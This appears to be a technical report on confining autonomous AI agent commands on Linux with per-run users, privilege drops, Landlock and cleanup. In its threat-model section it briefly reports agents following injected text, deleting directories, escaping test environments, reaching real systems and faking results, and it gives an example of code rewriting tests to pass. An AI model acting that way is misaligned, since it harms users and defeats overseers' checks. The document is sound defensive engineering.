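# Sandboxing autonomous agent runs on Linux with separate users, Landlock, cgroups and process-group kills

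## What an agent's command runs as, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to do things like search a codebase, edit a file or run a shell command. A command starts a program, and on Linux a program normally has all the permissions of whoever started it. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program can do to the computer it runs on.

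The Linux kernel offers several ways to reduce those permissions. An administrator can give every agent task its own user account with few rights, restrict its file access with the Landlock security module, cap its CPU and memory, set a time limit, and kill every process the task started once the task ends. Each measure has gaps that another must cover. These gaps are easier to see after following a single command from the model's text to a running process.

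### From text to a running process

A language model only produces text, so it can't run a command itself. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets the company's Claude models use the bash shell, describes a typical arrangement. The model replies with a structured block that names a command. An application runs the command in a shell session it owns, then sends the output back to the model. That application is the agent runtime, the program that passes a model's requests to tools and returns the results. Each such exchange is a tool call, and a run is one agent task from start to finish, usually with many tool calls.

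Suppose the model has just edited a Python project and asks to run its test suite with `python -m pytest`. The runtime is a process, which is a running program with its own memory and an identifying number called the process ID. It starts the tests by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Programs need system calls to open files, send data over a network and start other programs, so the kernel can refuse any of these actions.

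Starting a program takes two calls, `fork` and `execve` (exec for short). Fork copies the calling process. According to the Linux manual page *fork(2)*, parent and child begin with the same memory contents in separate memory spaces, so nothing the child later writes to its memory affects the parent. Exec then replaces the program inside the child with the requested one. Per the Linux manual page *execve*, this doesn't create a new process. The process keeps its ID and every other attribute outside a fixed list of exceptions.

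Confinement depends on those two rules. By default, the test suite runs with the runtime's permissions. But between fork and exec the child still runs trusted code, so a short piece of code there, the launcher, can drop permissions before the requested program starts. The test suite inherits these restrictions through exec, and any processes it starts inherit them through fork. The launcher should be short partly because, after a multithreaded runtime forks, the child can safely call only a limited set of functions until exec.

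Some runtimes reuse one shell for multiple commands. Anthropic's tool, for example, keeps one bash process alive across tool calls so that the working directory and environment variables persist. In such a runtime, the shell itself needs the restrictions, since every command runs inside it or as its child.

### What the process inherits

The user a command runs as matters most. The kernel identifies each user by a number, the UID, and uses it to decide ownership and permissions. A child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. The kernel uses these IDs to decide which files a process may access and which other processes it may send signals to. A signal is a short notification that the kernel delivers to a process, often to end it. A program can catch or ignore SIGTERM, the ordinary request to terminate, but it cannot catch,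 block or ignore SIGKILL, as Linux man-pages' *signal(7)* specifies. So if the test suite runs under the runtime's UID, a stray line in a test can read the runtime's configuration files or kill the runtime. If the runtime runs as root, the administrator account, the test suite inherits root's control of the whole machine.

Exec can raise a process's permissions in one case. Some program files carry a set-user-ID (setuid) bit, and when a process executes one, its effective UID becomes that of the file's owner, which is often root. The no_new_privs process flag makes the kernel ignore this bit. Without the flag, a command could escape the limits of its assigned UID by exploiting a flaw in a setuid program.

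The child also inherits open files. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, which Linux man-pages' *open(2)* defines as a small nonnegative integer that indexes the process's table of open files. The program uses this number to read and write the file. Fork copies the table, and by default the descriptors stay open across exec. Changing the user doesn't remove this access, because the kernel checks ownership and mode when a process opens a file, not at each read. A test suite that inherits a descriptor for the runtime's database can therefore read from it even if its UID isn't allowed to open the database.

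How serious this is depends on the runtime's language. Python's standard way to start a program is `Popen`, which defaults to `close_fds=True` according to the Python documentation. With that setting, Python closes every descriptor except 0, 1 and 2 (standard input, output and error) before the new program begins. A runtime in another language may have to close them explicitly.

Environment variables are named strings that a program receives when it starts, and many services keep passwords and API keys in them. Exec takes the list of variables as an argument, so the launcher can pass a short list that contains no secrets. According to the Python documentation, a new process gets the current process's whole environment unless the caller supplies another. Older sample code from Anthropic starts `/bin/bash` through `Popen` without specifying a user or an environment, so the shell inherits both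 from the runtime. Clearing the environment takes little work and is worth doing, but a command that keeps the runtime's UID can still read the file from which the runtime loaded its keys.

The test suite doesn't strictly need to inherit network access, because like any ordinary Linux process it can connect to any address the machine can reach. That includes services that listen only on the machine itself, whose operators may have assumed that every local program was safe to trust.

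All these processes, both the runtime's and the agent's, send their system calls to one kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel can defeat several restrictions at once, however carefully the administrator has set them. *OS isolation*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, ranks containers, which still share the host's kernel, one level below virtual machines, which boot their own.

### The threat model

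One way to address these risks is to inspect commands before running them. Older guidance from Anthropic includes a sample function that rejects any command containing a dangerous pattern such as `rm -rf /`, alongside advice to isolate the environment, limit resources, run with minimal user permissions and log every command. A pattern list catches some accidents, but it can't show whether `python -m pytest` is safe, because that command's effects depend on what the project's files contain.

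It is safer to treat the command and everything it starts as untrusted. The trusted parts are the kernel, the launcher and the supervisor, which is the part of the runtime that starts, watches and ends a run from outside the sandbox. VirtusLab, a software consultancy, likewise assumes in its threat model for coding agents on developers' own machines that the agent can't be relied on to behave well. It argues that people can't verify every action an agent takes, but they can verify the isolation around it. It is right to focus on the isolation, though verifying it is less complete than it sounds because the sandbox shares the host's kernel.

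An agent can cause harm simply because the model makes a mistake. VirtusLab mentions developers who report that agents deleted the wrong directory, including home folders. An agent also reads documentation, dependencies and web pages, and if one of them contains text written to look like an order, the model may follow it. Programs can also cause harm without any bad decision by the model. A test that has an infinite loop or keeps creating processes will exhaust a machine whether an agent or a human starts it.

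A model may also act outside its task. METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In 2026 laboratories reported that agents had reached real systems from test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, which is a good reason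 not to design a sandbox around a theory of why a model misbehaves.

The kernel can't distinguish between these causes, because a mistaken deletion and a malicious one use the same system call. A defender can instead list the things worth protecting and check which of them a process can reach.

Credentials deserve the most care because someone who obtains an SSH key or a cloud token can keep using it long after the supervisor has killed every process. The only good protection is to keep the command from reading credentials at all. Next come host files, which include the machine's configuration, the runtime's own code, and startup scripts or scheduled tasks, through which a change can survive a reboot. Other runs on the same host may belong to other people, and if all runs share one UID, their source code and results are as exposed as the host's files. Machine capacity means CPU time, memory,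 disk space and the number of processes the kernel can track. Outside systems, whose owners never agreed to take part, are everything reachable over the network.

The UT Austin slides illustrate the same list with a homework grader that runs students' programs, and they also apply it to agents that build or test unfamiliar repositories. One submission reads the grader's SSH directory and posts it to a web address. Another creates processes in a loop until every other grading job is starved of resources. A third starts a background process that keeps running after grading has finished. A fourth rewrites the test file so that every test passes.

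Restrictions on users, files or memory can't stop a run from spoiling its own results. The agent's job is to change the project, so it needs write access to the project's files, which usually include the tests. VirtusLab points to a related problem with git hooks, build scripts and other files that developers' tools execute automatically. An agent can legitimately change one of these inside its workspace, and the changed file then runs later, when a person uses the project with full permissions. Somebody therefore still has to review the output of a sandboxed run.

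### The worked example

The rest of this report uses one example. The host has 16 CPUs and 64 GiB of memory, and it handles many runs at once. Run 17 has the UID 30017, which no other run uses at the same time, and a workspace at `/srv/runs/17` that holds a copy of the project. It is limited to 2 CPUs, 4 GiB of memory and 256 processes. The command runs the project's test suite and has a time limit of ten minutes.

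A different project would need different limits. The slides from UT Austin use the same ten-minute limit for a comparable job, with 1 GiB and 128 processes. With two CPUs for ten minutes, run 17 can use at most 20 minutes of processor time. Its ceilings are an eighth of the host's CPUs and a sixteenth of its memory. Eight such runs at full load would therefore occupy every CPU, and sixteen at their memory ceiling would leave no memory for the supervisor, so the operator still has to keep track of how many runs are active.

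If a test in run 17 creates processes in a loop, it eventually reaches the process limit of its cgroup, a kernel group of processes that share such limits. The next fork then fails with EAGAIN, the error that Linux man-pages list for this case. The test suite probably crashes, and the other runs continue.

The model should be told why a job ended. The slides recommend that the supervisor record the signal that ended each job, its processor time, its peak memory and any out-of-memory kills. A grader needs this record to tell a failed test from a job that hit a resource limit. An agent arguably needs it more, since a model that is told only "tests failed" may try to fix code that was never broken.

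The table gives the layers that apply to run 17.

| Layer | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Clean environment and closed descriptors | Which secrets and open files the command receives from the runtime |
| Separate UID with file permissions | Which files the run can open by ownership and mode, and which processes it can signal |
| no_new_privs | Whether a program that the run starts later can gain privileges, for example through a setuid file |
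| Landlock | Which directories the run can use, and for what, even where file permissions would allow more |
| Network restrictions | Which outside hosts and local services the run can contact |
| seccomp, a filter on system calls | Which requests the run can make to the kernel at all |
| cgroup ceilings | How much CPU and memory the run can use, and how many processes it can have at once |
| Timeout | When the supervisor stops waiting and ends the command |
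| Process-group and cgroup kills | Which of the run's processes die when the supervisor ends it |

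## Giving each run its own unprivileged user

Moving all agent work to one shared account would protect the runtime but leave the runs exposed to one another. A test in run 17 could still edit run 18's results or kill its processes, because both would run as the same user. With a separate UID for each run, the permission checks that protect the operator's files from a run also protect other runs from it.

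Unix users originally separated people who shared a machine, but most accounts on a modern system belong to services. Android gives every app its own user, as *dynamic users with systemd* recounts. That post is from 2017 and is by the developers of systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions.

### How the kernel checks access to a file

When a process opens `/srv/runs/17/project/app.py` for reading, the kernel walks the path from the root directory, one component at a time. The process needs search permission, which the execute bit grants, on every directory along the way. Without it, the call fails with EACCES ("Permission denied"), according to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. When a component is a symbolic link, the kernel resolves the link and continues from its target, following at most 40 links for one path.

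For each directory and for the file at the end, the kernel picks one set of permission bits:

1. If the process's UID matches the file's owner, the owner's bits apply.
2. Otherwise, if the file's group matches the process's group or one of its supplementary groups (further groups it belongs to), the group's bits apply.
3. Otherwise, the bits for everyone else apply.

The kernel applies only the first set of permission bits that matches the process, whether owner, group or other. An owner whose bits forbid reading therefore can't read the file, even if everyone else can. An access control list (ACL) adds entries for named users and groups, which the kernel checks after the owner and before everyone else.

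Root bypasses most of the checks above through capabilities, the separate privileges into which Linux divides root's power. A process with CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE passes all of these checks, except that it can execute a file only if at least one execute bit is set. CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH is enough to read any file. A separate UID therefore doesn't stop a process that keeps either capability from reading other users' files.

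Because the kernel checks search permission on each directory in a path, one closed directory protects everything below it. Run 18 needs search permission on `/srv/runs/17` to reach any file there by name, so it doesn't matter if run 17's tests write reports with permissive modes.

### Who can signal or trace whom

Each process has three user IDs. The real UID identifies who owns the process, the effective UID decides most permissions, and the saved UID lets a setuid program switch its effective UID back and forth. According to the Linux man-pages' *kill(2)*, a process may signal another if its real or effective UID equals the target's real or saved UID, or if it has the CAP_KILL capability. In ordinary programs all three IDs are the same, so one process can signal another if both have the same UID.

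SIGCONT, which resumes a stopped process, is an exception. A process can send it to any process in the same session, even one running as a different user, which is one reason for the launcher to start a new session.

A command that calls `kill(-1, SIGKILL)` sends SIGKILL to every other process it has permission to signal. If run 17 shared the runtime's UID, the call would kill the runtime and every other run under that UID. With run 17 under its own UID, 30017, the call kills only that run's other processes.

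Tracing is more intrusive because it lets a process such as a debugger read and change another process's memory, using the `ptrace` system call. According to the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, the kernel first checks that the target's real, effective and saved UIDs all match the caller's, and that its three group IDs do too, unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE. The target must then be "dumpable", an attribute that a process can lose when it changes user. Finally, the kernel's security modules can deny access, for instance because the target has capabilities that the caller lacks.

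The same kind of check protects sensitive files under `/proc`, where the kernel publishes information about each process. One of these files contains the process's startup environment. A command that shares the runtime's UID may be able to read the runtime's API keys there, even though the launcher cleared the command's own environment.

The Yama security module restricts tracing, but it doesn't make a shared UID safe. At Yama's default setting, a process can attach only to its own descendants unless the target has named it as a permitted tracer. This restriction applies to attaching, but reading another process's environment requires only the weaker read check. With Yama's restriction turned off, a process may attach to any other dumpable process under the same UID, according to Linux kernel documentation.

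According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel also checks UIDs when a process changes scheduling priorities or CPU affinity, and it counts some resources per UID. Runs that share a UID could slow one another down or use up a shared limit on file watches.

### Reserving the numbers and creating the workspace

A UID separates a run only if nothing else on the machine uses that number. systemd publishes a list of the conventional ranges:

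| UIDs | Usual purpose |
|---|---|
| 0 | root |
| 1–999 | System services |
| 1000–60000 | Regular users |
| 61184–65519 | systemd's dynamic users |
| 65534 and 65535 | The "nobody" user, and a value that older programs treat as invalid |
| 65536–524287 | No established purpose |
| 524288–1879048191 | Containers |

Run 17's user ID lies in the range for regular users, so an administrator who adds a colleague could accidentally give them the same ID. To prevent this, the operator can lower the upper limit for human accounts in `/etc/login.defs` to 29999 and reserve 30000 to 30999 for runs. Each reserved ID should also have an entry in the user database, because other software checks there before it takes an ID. A company directory such as LDAP may assign IDs from the same range, so it needs the same reservation.

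According to systemd's documentation, other packages may allocate user IDs from the range that starts at 65536. Tools for rootless containers commonly do. User IDs from 2147483648 upwards are a poor choice because some programs, and even parts of the kernel, mishandle them.

A thousand user IDs are enough for the example host. If it ran sixteen ten-minute runs at a time, it would use 96 IDs an hour and take more than ten hours to return to the first. The supervisor should assign IDs under a lock and record each assignment on disk, so that after a restart it doesn't give run 17's ID to another run while run 17's processes are still alive.

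Next, the supervisor creates the workspace:

```sh
install -d -o root -g root  -m 0711 /srv/runs
install -d -o root -g 30017 -m 0770 /srv/runs/17
```

Mode 0711 lets a run pass through `/srv/runs` without listing the other runs. Mode 0770 gives full access to root and to group 30017, whose only member is run 17. The project copy goes into a subdirectory owned by UID 30017.

Root owns the workspace because a directory's owner can change its mode at any time. If run 17 owned the workspace, a single `chmod 777` would open it to every other run. Through its group, the run can create and delete files there but can't change the directory's mode. AWS's *Run jobs as dedicated OS users*, documentation for a service that runs queued jobs on worker machines, describes a similar arrangement in which only the worker agent's user and the job user's primary group can enter a session's directory. The worker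 agent stores each queue's credentials behind the same restriction.

By default, that service also runs a job as the worker agent's own user if the job's queue has no assigned user. The agent's user can use `sudo` to become any queue's user, so a job with this setting missing gets more access than any correctly configured job. A supervisor that has no free UID should refuse to start the run instead of running it as its own user.

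### Dropping privileges in the right order

The launcher begins with privileges, since an ordinary process can't switch to an arbitrary UID. It must lose them before it starts the command. In C, the essential calls are:

```c
if (setgroups(0, NULL) != 0)               _exit(126);
if (setresgid(30017, 30017, 30017) != 0)   _exit(126);
if (setresuid(30017, 30017, 30017) != 0)   _exit(126);
if (getgroups(0, NULL) != 0)               _exit(126);
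if (setuid(0) != -1)                       _exit(126);
if (prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0) != 0) _exit(126);
```

The first call removes all supplementary groups and needs the CAP_SETGID capability, according to Linux man-pages' *getgroups, setgroups*. The second sets the real, effective and saved group IDs, and the third sets the corresponding user IDs.

The process must change its user last because doing so gives up the privilege it needs to change its groups. *POS36-C. Observe correct revocation order while relinquishing privileges*, a rule in the Software Engineering Institute's secure coding standard, shows the mistake in a program that calls `setuid` before `setgid`. The program is no longer root when it tries to change its group, so an attacker who later takes control of it can regain the old group's privileges. Supplementary groups are easy to forget because `setuid` doesn't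 normally change them. If the runtime belongs to the `docker` group, for example, a command that keeps this membership can usually ask the Docker service to do things as root.

This mistake also turns up in real code. In a 2016 Launchpad bug report, a reviewer questioned a Python routine that set the user before the group. The reviewer also asked why the routine removed supplementary groups only if the caller had configured a group, instead of always removing them.

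Every call can fail, and a launcher that ignores the error may start the command as root. Checking return values isn't quite enough, so SEI recommends trying `setuid(0)` after the drop and treating success as an error. This test is particularly useful when the launcher starts as an ordinary user with CAP_SETUID, because moving from one ordinary UID to another doesn't clear capabilities. The launcher has to drop them explicitly, and the test catches a failure to do so.

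The last call sets `no_new_privs`, which stops setuid bits, setgid bits and file capabilities from adding privileges at exec, so `sudo` doesn't work inside the run. Child processes inherit the flag and no process can unset it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*.

The no_new_privs flag affects only exec. A process that still has CAP_SETUID can call `setuid` with the flag set, so the flag can't make up for an incomplete privilege drop. The flag may also keep a security module from tightening its restrictions at exec, so an operator who relies on SELinux or AppArmor to confine particular programs should check that those restrictions still take effect.

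The launcher then supplies a new environment. Run 17 needs only `PATH`, `LANG`, `HOME` and `TMPDIR`, with the last two pointing into the workspace. A stale `HOME` would make tools look for configuration in the runtime's home directory, where the new UID should get only errors. According to its PyPI page, *A⁴U²*, a small tool that runs coding agents as a separate Unix user, keeps only `LANG` and `TERM` unless the caller names more variables. If an operator adds an API key this way, every program in the run can read it.

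### Passing files in and out

Most runs need some files from outside, such as a package cache or a dataset. The operator can grant read access through an ACL on the shared directory:

```sh
setfacl -R -m g:agent-inputs:rX /srv/shared/packages
```

The capital `X` grants search permission on directories without making ordinary data files executable. *Admin Hardening Options*, a guide to sandboxing coding agents on research clusters, uses a similar rule to let agent accounts read a laboratory's data. The launcher then passes the `agent-inputs` group to `setgroups` instead of an empty list, and the check after the privilege drop must confirm that the process has exactly that supplementary group. The Rust example in Fuchsia's *setgroups* also leaves a process with one chosen group.

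If only run 17 may read a dataset, the ACL can list UID 30017 directly, but the supervisor has to remove that entry after the run. Either way, the run also needs search permission on every parent directory.

Shared inputs should be read-only. The cluster guide also proposes a common group for agents that work together, but if the group can write to a directory, one run can change what another reads from it. The PyPI tool sets up the agent's home so that both the agent and the developer can edit its files. That's convenient, but the tool's documentation acknowledges that sharing installed programs is dangerous, because a malicious agent could modify one and wait for the developer to run it.

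Collecting a run's results can expose secrets if the supervisor runs as root. Suppose it expects a report at `/srv/runs/17/report.xml`. A command in the run can replace this file with a symbolic link to the runtime's key file. UID 30017 can't read the keys, but root can, so the supervisor would copy them into the run's results. Checking for a link before opening the file doesn't prevent this, because a process in the run can swap the file after the check and before the supervisor opens it.

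The kernel can enforce the rule while it resolves the path. The `openat2` system call starts from a given directory and accepts flags that restrict how the path is resolved. The Linux man-pages describe three useful flags. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` blocks symbolic links, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` prevents crossing into another mounted filesystem, and `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the starting directory as the root, so neither an absolute path nor `..` leads out of it. A supervisor can use all three when it opens a test report.

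Those flags don't cover hard links, because a hard link is another name for the same file, not a pointer to a path. After opening the report, the supervisor should inspect the open descriptor and accept only a regular file of reasonable size that belongs to UID 30017 and has only one name. It should also open the file in non-blocking mode, since a named pipe in the report's place could otherwise make the supervisor wait forever.

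A simpler way is for the supervisor to start a small helper, drop it to UID 30017 and have it send the report back through a pipe. The kernel then applies the run's own permissions, so following a link to the key file fails with "Permission denied". The run's other processes can interfere with the helper, so the supervisor must treat its output as untrusted. Where possible, it's best to end the run before collecting the report, so that no process remains to swap files. Root should also wait until the run has ended before deleting the workspace or changing its ownership.

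### Reusing a UID

Linux records a file's owner as a numeric UID. If run 17 has UID 30017 and leaves a file in `/var/tmp`, a later run with the same UID will own that file. *dynamic users with systemd* gives this as the reason distributions rarely delete service accounts, since deleting one frees its UID for another service.

Deleting and recreating accounts can make matters worse. By default, `useradd` picks a user ID above those of all existing regular accounts, so removing the newest account and adding another usually returns the same ID. VOLTTRON's *Agent Isolation Mode* illustrates the risk. VOLTTRON is a platform for monitoring and control software that creates a Unix user for each installed agent (an ordinary program, not a language model). When someone uninstalls an agent, the platform deletes its user and its installation directory. But an operator may have given that agent a database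 directory elsewhere, and those files keep the old ID, so a new user who received that ID would own them.

Before it returns 30017 to the pool, the supervisor should go through everything that could still carry the number:

| What can remain | Where to look | What it could do to the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | The run's cgroup | Read its files, signal it or trace it |
| Files | The workspace, `/tmp`, `/var/tmp`, `/dev/shm` and any other writable directory | Feed it old data, or expose the previous run's data to it |
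| Setuid files that belong to UID 30017 | The same directories | Let another user run a program as UID 30017 |
| Shared memory, semaphores and message queues | `ipcs` and `/dev/mqueue` | Connect it to leftover data |
| Scheduled jobs | The queues of `cron` and `at` | Start an old command under its UID |
| ACL entries | Shared input directories | Give it access meant for run 17 |

The supervisor has to kill leftover processes first because a surviving process can recreate anything else on the list. Some leftovers are easier to prevent than to find. The `crontab` and `at` commands normally rely on setuid or setgid bits to write to their queues, so no_new_privs usually stops a run from scheduling jobs. Mounting the workspace with the `nosuid` option disables setuid files there. If any cleanup step fails, the supervisor should not reuse the user ID until someone has investigated.

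systemd can do much of this work. With `DynamicUser=yes`, it picks an unused UID when a service starts and releases it when the service stops. The setting makes nearly the whole directory tree read-only, gives the service its own `/tmp` and `/var/tmp`, and deletes these together with the service's shared memory and message queues at the end. Before assigning a number, systemd also checks the user database and looks for leftover shared-memory and message-queue objects under it.

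Files that must survive go into a state directory, which systemd keeps below a directory that only root can enter, so another service that later receives the same UID can't reach them. A supervisor with a fixed pool of UIDs can use the same approach. If people need to review run 17's workspace later, the supervisor can move it into a root-only archive and safely reuse the UID without changing the owner of every file.

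For a new runtime on a systemd host, `DynamicUser` is the better default because it leaves less cleanup code to get wrong. Its range has 4,336 UIDs, far more than the example host needs at one time. The whole run should be one service. If each tool call were a separate service, the UID could change between calls, and systemd would then have to change the owner of all the project's files before continuing.

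A fixed pool of UIDs suits hosts without systemd, runtimes that manage several UIDs themselves, and operators who want permanent UIDs for firewall rules or disk quotas. The worked example uses a pool, which also makes each step visible. A newer systemd service, nsresourced, temporarily assigns UIDs for user namespaces, in which a process has its own mapping of user numbers. To avoid leftover files, systemd lets these processes write only to filesystems they allocate themselves or that an administrator has explicitly allowed.

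### What a separate UID leaves open

The most common gap in this separation is files that everyone can read. Many programs create files with mode 0644, and some systems leave home directories open to other users. Any run can then read a password stored in another user's configuration file. Before relying on UIDs, the operator should log in as an unused run user and search for readable files outside the system directories. Landlock closes much of this gap by restricting a run to named directories, regardless of file modes.

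The shared `/tmp` directory usually has a sticky bit, which keeps users from deleting one another's files, but two runs can still exchange data there through readable files. Programs that use predictable file names can also collide. Giving each run a private `/tmp` works for all programs, while setting `TMPDIR` helps only with those that respect it.

By default, any user can list the machine's processes and read their command lines, so every run can read a token passed as a command-line argument. The `hidepid` option for `/proc` hides other users' processes, but secrets still shouldn't be passed as arguments.

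Giving each run its own UID also lets firewall rules match that run's traffic, though a UID doesn't restrict network access by itself.

User separation also fails when two runs share a UID. *Admin Hardening Options* proposes one additional account for each person, so that `alice` works with an agent called `alice_ai`. This keeps Alice's SSH keys from her agents, but two of her agents can still interfere with each other. The guide recommends adding a sandbox to limit each session to one project. Bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own view of the filesystem, can provide some protection even between processes with the same UID, because a file missing from that view can't be opened by name. The guide therefore goes too far when it claims that no amount of bubblewrap can protect files from a process with the same UID. A separate UID is still valuable because it protects files even if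 someone exposes the wrong directory by mistake.

All of these users share one kernel. AWS advises customers to run workloads that need stronger separation, such as the kind virtual machines provide, on a separate fleet of machines.

### Whether the setup is worth it

Running the agent under the developer's own account needs no setup, because all the tools are installed, the project is already there, and edited files have the right owner. But every command the agent runs can then access the developer's SSH keys, browser data and other projects.

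Estimates of the effort needed to set up dedicated accounts vary with the setting. *Admin Hardening Options* rates it as high, because a cluster needs new accounts, groups, ACLs and job-scheduler records for each person. The tool on PyPI needs root access once and then creates the account with a single command. According to its documentation, the remaining nuisance is having to reinstall programs that the developer keeps in a home directory. VOLTTRON has a similar problem with Python environments, since each agent's user needs access to every directory on the path to the interpreter. Its documentation also warns that operators can't revert an installation to the old mode.

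The privileged launcher adds a risk of its own. The tool on PyPI installs a setuid program that only one group may execute, and checks the program's hash before each use. VOLTTRON gives its platform user limited `sudo` rights. Both add code that can change users, and a mistake in that code could be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. The code should accept a run number, look up the UID itself and refuse anything outside the reserved range. The part of the runtime that handles the model's text doesn't need root.

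A single extra account removes most of the risk to personal files for a developer running one agent on a laptop, and a new UID for every run adds little unless the agents work on projects that must be isolated from each other. On a server, the operator writes the allocation and cleanup code once, and then each run needs a few system calls and some file deletion. Sharing a UID to save that work is hard to justify on a host like the one in the example, where runs may belong to different people.

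## Limiting file access with Landlock

Landlock protects files that a separate UID leaves exposed because every user can read them. The launcher lists the directories the run needs, and the kernel then refuses to open files anywhere else.

Landlock is a Linux security module, a part of the kernel that adds checks to the ordinary permission checks. With older modules such as SELinux and AppArmor, an administrator is expected to write the policy. Mickaël Salaün, who maintains Landlock, wanted any program to be able to restrict itself without special privileges. He started in 2016 with an extension to seccomp, then rebuilt the project around eBPF (small programs that run inside the kernel). He later dropped eBPF, partly because attackers can use it against the kernel. The 34th version of the patches shipped with Linux 5.13 in 2021, as Salaün recounts in *Landlock*, his article on the module's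 design.

Salaün intended Landlock for developers who trust their own program until an attacker takes it over. A launcher can't trust the agent's command even at the start, but it can use the same system calls.

### Building the ruleset

The first call, `landlock_create_ruleset`, takes a list of actions for the ruleset to handle, which the kernel will deny by default. The original version of Landlock offered 13 file actions: executing, reading or writing a file, listing a directory, removing a file or directory, and creating each of seven types of file. The second call, `landlock_add_rule`, adds an exception that allows some of these actions on one file, or on one directory and everything below it. The third, `landlock_restrict_self`, enforces the ruleset on the caller.

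For run 17, the core of the launcher looks like this:

```c
static void allow(int ruleset, const char *path, __u64 actions)
{
    struct landlock_path_beneath_attr rule = { .allowed_access = actions };

    rule.parent_fd = open(path, O_PATH | O_NOFOLLOW | O_CLOEXEC);
    if (rule.parent_fd < 0) _exit(126);
    if (landlock_add_rule(ruleset, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH,
                          &rule, 0) != 0) _exit(126);
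    close(rule.parent_fd);
}

/* In the child, after it has switched to UID 30017: */
struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = { .handled_access_fs = ALL_ACTIONS };
int ruleset = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);
if (ruleset < 0) _exit(126);

allow(ruleset, "/usr", READ_ACTIONS | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_EXECUTE);
allow(ruleset, "/srv/runs/17", READ_ACTIONS | WRITE_ACTIONS);

if (prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0) != 0) _exit(126);
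if (landlock_restrict_self(ruleset, 0) != 0) _exit(126);
close(ruleset);
```

Names ending in `ACTIONS` stand for combinations of the kernel's flags. `WRITE_ACTIONS` includes creating, removing, truncating and moving files. An unprivileged process must set `no_new_privs` before the last call, or the kernel will not enforce the ruleset.

Landlock restricts only the actions that the ruleset handles, so that existing programs keep working after a kernel update. Suppose a launcher from 2021 handles all 13 original actions, and the host later gets a kernel that can also restrict truncation (cutting a file short). If the new kernel denied every action it knew about, tests that empty their log files would start to fail, although nobody had changed the launcher. The explicit list of handled actions prevents this, according to the kernel documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026). Because of the list,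 a kernel update also doesn't add newly supported actions to an existing ruleset, so somebody has to add them to the launcher and test the result.

A Landlock rule takes a file descriptor instead of a path. The kernel attaches the rule to the inode, its record of the file or directory, so the rule still applies after a rename. But if the supervisor deletes and recreates `/srv/runs/17`, processes that are already restricted have no rule for the new directory. The same can happen with a rule for a single file in `/etc`, because many programs update a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the old one.

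The launcher has to avoid following symbolic links when it adds rules for paths that the run can change. Run 17 can replace a subdirectory of its workspace with a symbolic link to `/`. If the launcher followed that link at the next tool call, it would give the run the subdirectory's permissions on the whole filesystem. `O_NOFOLLOW` keeps the launcher from following a link in the last component of the path. For deeper paths, `openat2` with `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` rejects links in any component.

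Alternatively, the supervisor can build the ruleset once, before the first command, and have each child enforce it. According to a comment in the source code of Tangled's *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)*, building a ruleset doesn't depend on the context of the process that builds it. The command must not inherit the ruleset's descriptor, because the command could then add a rule for `/` that would take effect at the next tool call. The kernel marks the descriptor to close on exec, and the launcher closes it anyway.

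A real test suite usually needs a few more rules. Programs commonly write to `/dev/null` and read the time zone and user database from `/etc`, and run 17 may also need the shared package directory. On distributions where `/lib` is a real directory rather than a link into `/usr`, `/lib` needs a rule with the execute action, because starting most programs also executes the dynamic loader there. It's better to list individual files in `/etc` than to allow the whole directory, which may hold readable configuration files containing passwords.

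Run 17's workspace rule doesn't include execution, but `python -m pytest` still works because the kernel executes the Python interpreter in `/usr`, and Python only reads the test files. The run can also execute code it has written in Python or any other interpreted language this way. Withholding the execute action only stops it from directly starting a program it has compiled or downloaded into the workspace. That is of limited use against hostile code, and projects that compile their tests need execution.

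### How the kernel decides

Each ruleset that a process enforces adds one layer to its Landlock domain. A process can perform a file action that Landlock controls only if both of these conditions hold:

1. In every layer that handles the action, at least one rule on the path from the file up to the root directory allows it.
2. The file permissions allow it, and so do any other security modules.

Suppose a test in run 17 tries to read `/srv/runs/18/report.xml`. Ordinarily this fails before Landlock checks the path, because UID 30017 has no search permission on `/srv/runs/18`. If an operator had mistakenly opened that directory and its files to everyone, Landlock would still block the read. The kernel would look for rules on the report itself, then on `/srv/runs/18`, `/srv/runs`, `/srv` and `/`, find none that allows reading, and return EACCES.

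The table applies the same rule to other requests from run 17.

| Request | Landlock | File permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute `/usr/bin/python3` | The `/usr` rule allows it | Allow it | Succeeds |
| Write to `/srv/runs/17/project/app.py` | The workspace rule allows it | Allow it | Succeeds |
| Read a colleague's notes, open to everyone, in `/home` | No rule | Allow it | Fails |
| Read a file in the workspace that only root may read | The workspace rule allows it | Refuse it | Fails |
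| Change a library in `/usr` | The `/usr` rule allows only reading and execution | Refuse it | Fails |

Rules within a layer can only add permissions. If the workspace rule allows writing, a narrower rule for `/srv/runs/17/project/tests` can't make the tests read-only, because the kernel still finds the workspace rule further up the path. So an operator who wants to hide one directory shouldn't allow access to its parent. Salaün recommends granting access as far down the tree as possible.

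The launcher can add a second Landlock layer that removes the test command's permission to rewrite its own tests. This layer's ruleset handles only writing, truncating, creating and removing, and allows those actions only in the directories where the tests leave their output, so reading is unaffected. The restriction applies only to that command and its children, so the agent can still edit tests in another tool call when the task requires it.

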